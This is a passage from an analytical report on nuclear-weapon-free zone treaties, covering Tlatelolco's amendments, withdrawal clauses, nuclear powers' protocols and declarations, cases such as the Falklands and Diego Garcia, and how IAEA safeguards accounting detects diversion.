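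Argentina also had a grievance over the Falkland Islands, which it claims. Britain had applied the treaty to the islands, and it acknowledged two decades after the 1982 war there that some of the ships it sent had carried nuclear depth charges. Chile ratified in 1974 without a waiver. It had little reason to bind itself before Argentina, its neighbour and rival, and both countries deposited their waivers on 18 January 1994.

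Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two countries' presidents began to visit each other's nuclear plants. At Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990, they agreed on a common nuclear policy. According to a statement by the two governments that the IAEA circulated in 1992, they would set up a joint system to account for nuclear material, conclude a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries, including taking any steps "necessary to update and improve the text".

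OPANAL's members amended the treaty three times between 1990 and 1992, each time dealing with a group of states still outside it. In 1990 they added "and the Caribbean" to the treaty's name. In 1991 they removed a clause that had excluded any new state whose territory was disputed between a Latin American country and an outside power. The clause had blocked Belize, which Guatemala claimed, and Guyana, much of which Venezuela claims. The new text admits any independent state in the zone that belonged to the UN on 10 December 1985, as both Belize and Guyana did. Belize joined in 1994.

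The amendment of 26 August 1992 was made for Argentina, Brazil and Chile. It transferred the power to carry out special inspections from OPANAL to the IAEA and barred the recipients of a state's reports from disclosing them without its consent. The amendment was closely coordinated with other steps that week. France had completed Protocol I two days earlier, and on the day of the vote the three governments issued a joint declaration on the treaty's entry into force for them, which the IAEA later circulated as *Declaration By the Governments of Argentina, Brazil and Chile*. The amending resolution welcomed their decision. The founders gave up some of their agency's authority and, in exchange, brought the region's two most advanced nuclear programmes under the treaty. They left the disputed article on peaceful explosions unchanged. The British claim to the Falklands also stood, and Argentina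 lodged a formal protest against it in December 1993, a month before ratifying the treaty.

OPANAL's 2025 submission probably gives the amendments too much credit when it says that the three became parties mainly because of them. Argentina and Brazil had committed in principle in November 1990, and by December 1991 they had signed an agreement opening all their nuclear material to the IAEA and to a joint agency of their own. After that they had little to fear from OPANAL's inspectors. The amendments made it easier to change course in public, because a government that has criticised a treaty for twenty years needs to point to something that has changed.

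The amendments also took effect one state at a time. The United Nations treaty register dates the change of name from 17 September 1991 for Grenada, 24 October 1991 for Mexico and 30 May 1994 for Brazil. By 1998 the Dutch series listed only thirteen states that had accepted the new inspection rules, so for years neighbouring states were bound by different versions of the same treaty. This did little harm because the IAEA was already inspecting under its own agreements.

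Cuba's objections were about the United States. When it signed in March 1995, it declared that American hostility, the economic blockade, and the naval base at Guantánamo, through which it said American ships carrying nuclear weapons passed, were still obstacles to its membership. It added that staying in the treaty would depend on a solution to the occupation of its territory. These obstacles remained when Cuba ratified on 23 October 2002, but by then the Soviet Union had been gone for a decade and every other state in the region had joined. In May 2002 an American official had also accused Cuba of research on biological weapons. The timing suggests that Cuba joined Tlatelolco and the NPT together as an easy way to answer that accusation.

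The four holdouts, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Cuba, all joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco before the NPT. Argentina and Chile joined the NPT in 1995, Brazil in 1998, and Cuba less than two weeks after it joined Tlatelolco. They had long called the NPT discriminatory, whereas Tlatelolco has no privileged class of members. The order in which they joined may be the best evidence that a regional treaty can attract governments that a global one cannot, but it is not conclusive, because the same changes of government made both treaties acceptable.

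### Counting ratifications

No later treaty copied Article 29. Once a fixed number of states have ratified one of the other four treaties, it takes effect for all that have ratified. Rarotonga needed eight ratifications and reached that number in sixteen months. Bangkok needed seven of its ten signatories to ratify, which took fifteen months. The Central Asian treaty needed all five states, which gave each a veto, and took two and a half years. None of the four requires action by the nuclear powers to take effect. This has proved wise, since no nuclear-weapon state has signed Bangkok's protocol in more than thirty years.

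Requiring a fixed number of ratifications is simpler and prevents a state from doing what Brazil did, because ratification means the same thing for everyone. However, early ratifiers have to wait for later ones. Pelindaba opened for signature on 11 April 1996 and needed twenty-eight ratifications, a bare majority of Africa's states. Only eleven had ratified by the end of 1999, according to *African Nuclear Weapons Free Zone Treaty*, a page by South Africa's foreign ministry. Eleven states with waivers would have been enough to start an agency under Tlatelolco's rules, but Pelindaba's eleven had to wait another decade before the treaty bound them.

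In *Accelerate the Ratification of the Pelindaba Treaty* (2003), Ogunbanwo, the zone's chief expert adviser, publicly pressed governments to hurry. In May 2006 the African Union's Peace and Security Council called the delay "a matter of concern", according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Entry-Into-Force of the Pelindaba Treaty a Step Closer* (2008).

Opposition to the zone explains only a few of the missing ratifications. In *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Enters into Force*, Horovitz (2009) gives Egypt as the clearest case, because it had come to refuse any further arms control step unless Israel joined the NPT. He attributes many of the others to weak governance. Most African governments had no nuclear industry and had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Ratifying Pelindaba would have taken parliamentary time and brought no visible change, so it remained a low priority.

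A small campaign pressed for the remaining ratifications. From 2007, with money from the Norwegian foreign ministry, the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria and the James Martin Center in California ran workshops and published a guide to ratification. A parliamentarians' network sent an organiser, Kaspar Beech, to five African capitals when twenty-four states had ratified, according to PNND's *2008 Pelindaba Report* (2008). One of his meetings was with the foreign affairs committee in Malawi. Twenty-six states had ratified by October 2008, and Malawi and Burundi were the last two needed, with Burundi ratifying on 15 July 2009. The campaigners wrote these accounts themselves, and some of the ratifications might have come anyway. Still, there were eleven ratifications in the first three and a half years, thirteen in the next eight, and four in the last year and a half or so, which suggests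 that asking in person made a difference.

### Staying in and getting out

All five treaties have unlimited duration and forbid reservations, which are statements that exempt a joining state from a clause or change the clause's effect on it. A state joining Tlatelolco can therefore choose when the treaty binds it, but must accept every clause. This is why Cuba and Argentina stated their grievances in declarations, which do not change their obligations.

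The treaties differ much more over withdrawal.

| Treaty | When a member may withdraw | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Circumstances connected with the treaty or its protocols affect, or may affect, its supreme interests or the peace and security of any member | 3 months |
| Rarotonga | Another member has violated a provision essential to the treaty's objectives or spirit | 12 months |
| Bangkok | Another member has committed a breach essential to the treaty's objectives | 12 months |
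| Pelindaba | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | 12 months |
| Central Asia | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme national interests | 12 months |

Tlatelolco is the easiest of the treaties to leave. The departing state judges its own interests, it may cite circumstances that have not yet arisen, and the other members have only three months to persuade it to stay. These terms suit a treaty whose drafters were trying to persuade governments to be the first to join. Pelindaba and the Central Asian treaty also leave the judgement to the departing state, but it must describe the events it considers extraordinary and then wait a year. Both a secret weapons programme and diplomacy could make considerable progress in that time.

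The Rarotonga and Bangkok treaties allow a member to withdraw only if another member violates the treaty. Even a serious threat from an outside power does not give it that right. Neither treaty requires a committee to confirm the violation first, so a government determined to leave could allege one. Rarotonga gives it some room to do so, because violations of the treaty's "spirit" also count. A Pacific government might, for example, cite the rotation of American bombers through Australia. But it would have to accuse a neighbour in public, which is harder than announcing that its own interests have changed.

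No state has withdrawn from any of the five treaties, so none of these clauses has been tested. On paper, the breach rule is stricter than the NPT, which lets a member leave on three months' notice when extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. If Australia decided it needed a bomb to deter China, it could lawfully leave the NPT but would still be bound by Rarotonga.

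## Promises from the nuclear-armed states

The protocols are meant to stop outside powers from attacking a zone's members with nuclear weapons and from keeping such weapons on islands they govern nearby. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have ratified most of the protocols open to them, though several attached statements about when their promises would lapse. The United States has ratified only those for Latin America, and none of the five has made such a promise to Southeast Asia.

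### What the protocols ask

Protocol I of Tlatelolco is for the outside countries that govern territory in the region, namely the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands. They agree to apply the treaty's bans (Article 1), its definitions of territory and of a nuclear weapon (Articles 3 and 5), and its duty to accept safeguards (Article 13) in those territories. Puerto Rico and Martinique therefore follow the same nuclear rules as Mexico, although neither can join the treaty.

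In Protocol II, the nuclear-weapon states make two promises. They will not contribute to any breach of the treaty in the zone, so they may not offer a member a bomb or ask it to host one. They also will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. This second promise is called a negative security assurance, whereas a positive one would be a promise to come to a victim's aid.

Later treaties changed the pattern a little. Rarotonga and Pelindaba each have an extra protocol against nuclear testing in the zone, because outside powers had tested bombs in both regions. Under these two treaties, the nuclear-armed states' promise not to attack also covers the territories of any outside state that has joined the territorial protocol. Bangkok and the Central Asian treaty have one protocol each.

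According to OPANAL, Tlatelolco's Protocol II has no expiry date and forbids reservations, while Protocol I does not forbid them. The treaty's withdrawal clause also applies to Protocol II, so a nuclear power could leave on three months' notice, citing its own view of its supreme interests.

### Who has joined

The table uses the status lists that Samuel and colleagues published in April 2026. A dash means the protocol is not meant for that state.

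| Protocol | What it asks | China | France | Russia | Britain | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco I | Apply the rules in territories | – | Ratified | – | Ratified | Ratified | Netherlands: ratified |
| Tlatelolco II | Respect the zone, no attack | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | – |
| Rarotonga 1 | Apply the rules in territories | – | Ratified | – | Ratified | **Signed only** | – |
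| Rarotonga 2 | Respect the zone, no attack | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | **Signed only** | – |
| Rarotonga 3 | No testing | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | **Signed only** | – |
| Bangkok | Respect the zone, no attack | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | – |
| Pelindaba I | Respect the zone, no attack | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | **Signed only** | – |
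| Pelindaba II | No testing | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | **Signed only** | – |
| Pelindaba III | Apply the rules in territories | – | Ratified | – | – | – | Spain: not signed |
| Central Asia | Respect the zone, no attack | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | **Signed only** | – |

The United States has signed but not ratified six protocols to the zone treaties. It signed the five Pacific and African protocols in 1996 and the Central Asian one in 2014. President Obama sent the first five to the Senate in 2011 and the sixth in 2015, but the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, has not acted on them.

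Outside Southeast Asia, the zone treaties have 95 parties, and all of them have a ratified promise from China, France, Russia and Britain. Only the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean also have one from the United States. All the other parties, including those in Southeast Asia, depend on a US policy that a president can change without anyone's approval. Since 1978, the United States has said, with varying exceptions, that it will not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that have none.

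Pacific governments have not drawn much attention to the gap. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that the Pacific Islands Forum sees little to gain from pressing the issue, which could cause friction with Washington. The gap has become more awkward since March 2025, when the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested many of its largest bombs, joined the zone.

In Central Asia, the three Western powers refused to sign until 2014. Article 12 of the treaty preserves the members' earlier agreements, including a 1992 defence pact with Russia. The Western governments feared that Russia might use the pact to justify bringing nuclear weapons back. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the zone's narrow boundaries made recognition easier, because a landlocked zone raises no questions about navies.

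Spain is the only other state that has not joined. It governs the Canary Islands, which lie inside the African zone, but has declined to sign Pelindaba's Protocol III because, it says, its existing commitments already cover all its territory.

### The exceptions

When a government joins a protocol, it may attach an interpretative declaration that explains how it reads its obligations. Some declarations only clarify a point, but others name circumstances in which the promise would no longer apply.

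The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all made declarations of the second sort about Protocol II of Tlatelolco, each covering the case of a Latin American state that commits aggression with the help of a rival nuclear power. Britain declared that it would then be free to reconsider how far the protocol bound it. The United States said it would consider such an attack incompatible with the attacker's duties under the treaty, which implies that its promise to that state would lapse. The Soviet Union reserved the right to review its commitments in that case, and also if a member did anything incompatible with its nuclear-free status.

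None of the three governments defined what help would count. Foreign troops fighting alongside the attacker surely would count, and arms sales or satellite images might. The nuclear power that made the promise would decide, probably during a war. The exception dates from the Cold War, when Cuba was the obvious worry, but it still figures in nuclear planning. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

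France and Russia also objected to Tlatelolco's polygon, which encloses a large area of high seas. OPANAL treats their declarations as a refusal to recognise the zone of application and as directly opposed to a fundamental clause of the treaty.

When France joined Protocol II, it also said that its promise not to attack left its right of self-defence intact. OPANAL does not include this statement in its list of objectionable declarations. Yet it could cover more situations than the other exceptions, because self-defence is lawful for every state under the UN Charter and France holds that it can include the use of nuclear weapons.

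In its 1973 declaration, China went further than the protocol required and promised not to send ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons through the territory, territorial sea or airspace of Latin American countries.

Declarations on the later protocols are broader. Britain's promise to the Pacific states lapses if a member joins a nuclear power in attacking Britain, its forces or its allies, or if the member is in material breach of its own non-proliferation obligations under the treaty. When the United States signed the African protocols in April 1996, White House official Robert Bell told reporters that they would not limit American options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction, although the protocol text contains no such exception. Washington was then accusing Libya of building an underground chemical weapons plant.

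### OPANAL's attempt to change the declarations

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a statement that excludes or modifies the legal effect of a clause is a reservation, whatever its author calls it. OPANAL argues that parts of the French, Russian, British and American declarations are reservations by this test, and that Protocol II therefore forbids them.

The argument is convincing for the British declaration, because a government that promises not to do something and then says it may reconsider has changed the promise. The American declaration is harder to fault because it is worded as an interpretation of the attacker's obligations, though the practical result is much the same.

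It is less clear what would happen if OPANAL won the argument. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, has issued guidance that a forbidden reservation is void. The state that made it normally remains bound without the reservation, unless it has shown that it would not have joined on those terms. The four powers might therefore be fully bound, but any of them might reply that it never agreed to an unconditional promise.

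OPANAL chose to negotiate. In November 2014 its General Conference asked the secretary-general for a plan to get the declarations revised or withdrawn. He wrote a legal study and then, with the help of the member states on OPANAL's Council, drafted short agreements called "adjustments" for the four governments to sign.

The drafts for France and Russia would address the actual objection by having both sides affirm that the polygon involves no claim of sovereignty or jurisdiction and so does not conflict with the law of the sea. In each declaration, this text would replace the paragraph that rejects the zone.

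The drafts for Britain and the United States keep the old paragraphs but add an agreed interpretation. Tlatelolco's members may not take part in any use of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers may not help them do so. A breach of either duty would break the whole arrangement, which implies that no separate exception is needed for such a breach.

This reasoning does not cover the case that worried London and Washington. A member could invade a neighbour with conventional weapons and the political backing of a nuclear power, without either of them breaking the treaty. The drafts also ask both governments to agree that nuclear weapons cannot be introduced into the zone "by any means whatsoever". Their navies would read that as a ban on carrying the weapons across the high seas within the zone's boundaries. Neither government was likely to sign the drafts.

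All four governments replied that their declarations remained in force and that they had no plans to update or withdraw them. OPANAL still describes the dialogue as constructive and recommends the approach to other zones. That seems generous, because the wording of the declarations has not changed in a decade. In its 2025 submission, OPANAL also mentions "consultative or jurisdictional" mechanisms that the zones could explore together. The obvious candidate is an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which the UN General Assembly can request without the nuclear powers' consent. One risk is that the court might find the declarations lawful.

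### Southeast Asia's unsigned protocol

Bangkok's protocol requires more than the other zones' protocols. Besides promising not to attack the members, a nuclear power would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, which includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones.

Suppose an American submarine is 150 nautical miles off the Philippines during a war with China. Under a promise like Tlatelolco's, the United States would be in breach only if it used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against a member of the zone. Under Bangkok's, the submarine could not fire a nuclear weapon at a nearby Chinese warship, or perhaps even at a target in China, because launching a missile is arguably a use of it at the place of launch. The protocol would limit how nuclear powers fight each other, which is a much bigger commitment than not attacking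 or threatening Southeast Asian countries with nuclear weapons.

The zone's boundary is also uncertain because China and several ASEAN members have overlapping claims in the South China Sea. A nuclear-armed state that signed could not be sure where its promise applied.

Samuel and colleagues describe the sea area as a deliberate political choice by ASEAN that reflected concern about the strategic importance of the South China Sea and the shipping routes around it. Some of the people they consulted thought that ASEAN had made its task harder by consulting the nuclear powers too little before 1995.

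ASEAN and the five powers came close to a deal once, when they agreed on a revised text in November 2011 and planned to sign it in Phnom Penh in July 2012. Shortly before the ceremony, France, Russia and Britain said they would attach reservations. France wanted to protect its right of self-defence, Britain wanted an exception in case a member developed weapons of mass destruction, and Russia was concerned about the passage of ships and aircraft. ASEAN would not accept the reservations and postponed the signing, which has still not taken place.

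OPANAL's experience suggests that ASEAN had a reason to refuse conditions. Once a nuclear power has joined with conditions, a region has no practical way to remove them. But refusing has left Southeast Asian states without any ratified promises, while Pacific states have four with exceptions.

China has been offering to sign since 1999, and Samuel and colleagues report that it has pledged to do so without reservations. China would give up little by signing, because it has said since its first test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Signing would also let China present itself as more respectful of the region than the United States. But China bases its missile submarines on Hainan island, beside the South China Sea. A promise never to use nuclear weapons in those waters would constrain the submarines, unless China held that the waters it claims are outside the zone.

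For years ASEAN preferred all five powers to sign together. In 2023 its foreign ministers said they would explore letting individual powers sign first, if those powers promised in writing to make no reservations. According to Samuel and colleagues, Thailand has been trying to find common ground with Britain, China and France, and there are rumours of American interest. But ASEAN's chair leads the talks, and the chair changes every year. By April 2026 no power had signed, and the officials the team consulted did not suggest that any would sign soon. It is not clear whether the talks have progressed since then.

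### The Falklands, 1982

When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain hurriedly sent a fleet. Some of its ships carried nuclear depth charges, anti-submarine weapons that were part of their normal equipment for a war with the Soviet Union. The government considered unloading the weapons but let them go south, and crews moved them to larger ships during the voyage. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence said it had never intended to use them and that no ship carrying them had entered the islands' territorial sea.

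If that account is accurate, Britain broke neither protocol. Protocol I required it to keep nuclear weapons out of the Falklands and their territorial sea, which was then three nautical miles wide. Tlatelolco's polygon did not yet apply, because its conditions were not met until 2002. A ship four miles from the coast was therefore outside the zone.

Britain's promise not to attack with nuclear weapons did not protect Argentina either. The promise covered only states for which the treaty was in force. Argentina had signed but not ratified it when the two countries fought, in Britain's only war against a Latin American country since the treaty opened for signature. Britain had made a wider promise in 1978 to non-nuclear members of the NPT and to states with similar binding commitments, but Argentina did not qualify.

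Argentina has been a full party since 1994, so today Britain could not lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against it unless the exception for aggression supported by a nuclear power applied. If Argentina attacked with, say, Chinese intelligence, the two governments might disagree about whether that counted as support.

Carrying nuclear weapons on the high seas would probably still be lawful. The polygon is now in force, but Protocol II does not clearly ban transit through it, and Britain would cite the freedom of navigation. OPANAL's draft adjustment would have given Argentina a much better argument that carrying them was unlawful.

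The episode also shows how little a region can find out for itself. Under its policy of neither confirming nor denying, Britain took twenty-one years to admit what the ships had carried. Britain removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in the 1990s, so this exact case cannot recur, but its missile submarines still patrol in secret.

### Diego Garcia

The map in the African treaty, the Treaty of Pelindaba, includes Diego Garcia. Under Protocol III, outside states agree to apply the treaty's rules in territories they govern within the zone, but the drafters invited only France and Spain to join it. They presumably left Britain out because an invitation would have implied that Britain was entitled to govern the island. Britain has ratified the protocols against nuclear attacks on members and nuclear testing, but declared that it accepts no obligations for Diego Garcia. No ratified commitment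 under the treaty therefore prevents the United States from keeping nuclear weapons there with British consent. It is not publicly known whether the United States has ever done so.

The agreement that Britain and Mauritius signed on 22 May 2025 would change this, but it has stalled. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) says that the necessary legislation failed to pass in the British Parliament. The United States had withdrawn its support amid tensions over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let it use the island for offensive operations against Iran. *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands* (Melley, 2026) reports that President Trump called the agreement a "terrible deal" in September 2026, at his first meeting with Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister. The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting,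 then said that Britain could not go ahead without American support.

Burnham now wants to "recast the arrangement". According to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026), he has suggested the American agreement with Denmark over Greenland as a possible model but has not made clear what he would change. He and the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan for further progress by the end of the year.

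Mauritius has become less patient. Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reported on 23 November 2026 that Ramgoolam was holding to a December deadline for a clear roadmap, and that without one Mauritius would consider other remedies under international law. He insists that Britain and the United States cannot settle the island's future without Mauritius. He has also reminded Burnham that a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying it.

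If the transfer takes place, Diego Garcia would become the territory of Mauritius, a Pelindaba member, and the treaty's ban on stationing nuclear weapons would clearly apply there. Mauritius could still allow visits by ships and aircraft that carry them. But Britain would have extensive rights over the island for 99 years, and the United States would not say what its bombers or submarines had on board. Mauritius would be responsible for enforcing the ban, but it might not be able to find out whether weapons were stationed on the island, because it would not run the base and might not be able to inspect it.

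The African Union has long supported Mauritius's claim to Diego Garcia, but Samuel and colleagues found that AFCONE, the Treaty of Pelindaba's commission, has no established procedure for taking up the conduct of outside states. They give Diego Garcia as the clearest example.

### Mongolia

Mongolia lies between Russia and China and hosted Soviet bases during the Cold War, which made it a possible nuclear target. After the Soviet forces left, it declared itself a nuclear-weapon-free state at the UN in 1992. It looked into joining what became the Central Asian zone, but the idea failed for legal reasons and because Mongolia shares no border with any of the five members.

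The UN's definition of a zone refers to a group of states, so Mongolia had no standard procedure to follow and built its status from national law and diplomacy. A February 2000 law bans the stationing and transit of nuclear weapons and their components, and applies to individuals, companies and foreigners as well as to the state. Mongolia could go further on transit than the zone treaties do partly because it is landlocked, so no navy needed access.

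In October 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement giving Mongolia political assurances. Mongolia then proposed a treaty with its two neighbours, wider agreements and a role for the UN Security Council, without success. In parallel declarations with Mongolia in 2012, the five states undertook to respect its nuclear-weapon-free status and to take no part in breaching it, but they refused to make a binding promise. Samuel and colleagues attribute the refusal mainly to fear that other individual states might ask for the same, and the five described Mongolia's case as unique.

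Mongolia therefore has weaker formal assurances than Kazakhstan, which has promises that four nuclear-armed states have ratified. The difference is smaller for the United States, which has not ratified a promise to either country. Mongolia's own commitment is also easier to undo, because its parliament could repeal the law without giving its neighbours a year's notice.

States such as Nepal or Sri Lanka, which have nuclear-armed neighbours and no zone to join, might want a similar status. They have no recognised way to obtain it, which Samuel and colleagues consider a structural gap in the system.

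### Do the promises protect anyone?

Sceptics can make a strong case that these promises do not constrain the nuclear-armed states. None of the protocols sets a penalty for breaking it. The UN Security Council could order a nuclear power to stop a violation, but each of the five powers asked to sign the protocols has a veto there. The State Department assured the Senate that the African protocols would require no change in American policy, which makes it unclear what Africa would gain from them. And in a crisis, the nuclear power itself would decide whether one of its exceptions applied.

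In a 1994 memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders after it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it took part in an attack in association with a nuclear power, an exception that closely resembles those in the zone protocols. Russia broke the promise about borders in 2014 and again in 2022. It has not used nuclear weapons, although its leaders have repeatedly hinted that they might. A ratified protocol has firmer legal standing than the memorandum, but the difference would probably not deter a government prepared to use a nuclear weapon.

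Defenders of the zones mostly reply that the promise not to attack was never the main benefit. Samuel and colleagues argue that a nuclear power recognises the region's choice as legitimate when it ratifies a protocol, but that the larger gain is keeping nuclear weapons out of local rivalries and military planning. According to OPANAL, the founders of the Treaty of Tlatelolco were convinced that nuclear weapons in any Latin American country would make that country a target. An enemy has one less reason to attack a country with no missile base, even if the enemy is willing to break its promises.

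Southeast Asia offers some support for this view. The nuclear powers have made it no promises since its treaty was signed in 1995, yet its members have remained as free of nuclear weapons as Latin America's, which have promises from all five. The protocols therefore do not seem necessary for keeping the weapons out. The comparison cannot show whether the promises deter attacks, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

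The argument about bases is weak because a foreign power normally needs the host's permission to station weapons, and the members have already promised one another to refuse it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the treaty itself rather than the protocols. The protocols add most where the outside power governs the land and needs no one else's permission, as in Martinique, the Falklands or Diego Garcia. There, the lesser-known promise to apply the zone's rules in overseas territories has more practical effect than the promise not to attack.

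The negative assurances are still useful in diplomacy because a small state can cite them when it asks a nuclear power to explain itself, as OPANAL did with four of those powers. In the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, governments committed to respecting their existing security assurances, including those under the zone protocols. Samuel and colleagues propose that the nuclear powers review whether their old exceptions still fit present conditions, which they could do without amending any treaty.

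## How compliance is checked

A zone's members can check each other's compliance fairly well, but they can seldom find out whether a nuclear power is keeping its promises. Each treaty obliges its members to accept IAEA safeguards, and no zone has a standing corps of inspectors of its own. The IAEA already inspects almost every country without nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the zones get professional inspections at very little cost.

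### Why inspectors can watch for a bomb

A nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs in nature in usable amounts. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the IAEA calls uranium highly enriched once that share reaches 20 per cent. Raising the share requires an enrichment plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. A government can design a bomb, machine its casing and test its conventional explosives in ordinary workshops, but it cannot get the nuclear material without one of these plants or a supplier who has one.

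Inspectors can therefore focus on a few places and measure what is there. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount from which a state might make one device, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also gives estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
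|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times help decide how often inspectors visit. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain a significant quantity and estimate how long each would take. They set the highest detection goals for short routes that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The analysis considers only what a state could do, not what its government intends, so the IAEA can inspect one country more than another without accusing the first of anything.

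### From a declaration to a conclusion

Each state starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. The IAEA divides the plants into "material balance areas", where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a running account for each area, much as a shop does for its stock, and periodically measures what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

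material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel opens the year with 120.0 kg of plutonium, receives 30.0 kg, ships 28.0 kg and measures 121.4 kg at the end:

120.0 + 30.0 − 28.0 − 121.4 = 0.6 kg

The plant should have 122.0 kg, so 0.6 kg is missing on paper. This could happen without theft, because powder sticks to pipes and equipment, and every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. For plants of this kind, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.5 per cent when an operator closes the balance, which is 0.6 kg on 120 kg. Even if nobody took anything, a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would appear about one year in three. The missing 0.6 kg is also less than a tenth of the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity of plutonium.

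A thief could try to conceal thefts within the measurement error by taking 0.6 kg every year, and would need more than thirteen years to collect 8 kg. To detect this, inspectors add up the gaps from successive years. After thirteen years the thefts would total 7.8 kg, while independent yearly errors of 0.6 kg would typically add up to only about 2.2 kg, because some cancel others. This method is less reliable when an instrument always errs in the same direction, because its errors accumulate as steadily as thefts would. Inspectors therefore test the operator's instruments and take their own samples. The IAEA has issued target values for measurement quality since 1993, building on earlier work by ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research.

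The method becomes less useful as plants get bigger. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The expected error for such plants is 1 per cent, which would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A yearly balance is not enough for a plant that size, so inspectors must be present continuously and check the accounts far more often. No member of a zone operates such a plant. Most reactor fuel in the zones comes in complete assemblies that inspectors can count, and for countable items the material unaccounted for should be zero.

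This arithmetic works because a kilogram of plutonium taken from a store is no longer there, whereas copying software leaves the original in place.

Between measurements, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. If the seal is intact and the cameras have recorded nothing odd, inspectors need not measure the contents again. They treat the fuel in a closed reactor core this way until the operator reopens the core. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved two independent systems of this kind for a dry storage facility in Brazil, so one broken camera does not force inspectors to remeasure everything stored there.

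Inspectors on routine visits compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to a laboratory. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. Their access is limited to points that the IAEA and the state have agreed on in advance. An operator might try to fool them with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for the day. Inspectors can counter such borrowing by visiting both plants at once.

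The main weakness is that a state may have an undeclared plant. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model for the Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear activities and admits inspectors to more places. Inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. The state may shield commercial secrets from view, provided inspectors can still do their work.

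Libya shows why this matters to the zones. It had a long-standing comprehensive safeguards agreement and signed the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996, yet it bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya had no Additional Protocol, and routine inspections did not expose the purchases. It admitted them in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts.

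At the end of each year the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state. If a state has no Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that its declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For states that have one, the IAEA may reach the "broader conclusion", usually after years of evaluation, that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For 2024 it reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others its conclusion covered only declared material. In June 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion, with another 63 under evaluation.

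Inspectors also need continued access to reach a conclusion. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that, without reports on its damaged nuclear sites and access to them, it could not conclude that all declared material was accounted for. The agency did not conclude that Iran had diverted any.

Some zone members have been checked far less than their treaties suggest. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine obligations. The original version also suspended the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA replaced the text in 2005 and no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for states that keep the old one. Thirteen states still had it in June 2025. Zambia, in the African zone, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in the Latin American zone, had switched to the new version within the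 previous year. Guinea, also in the African zone, had no safeguards agreement in force until 2026, seventeen years after the zone's treaty, which requires one, took effect.

Nobody suspects Guinea of building a bomb, but its case shows that membership of a zone does not prove a country has been inspected.

### What the zones add

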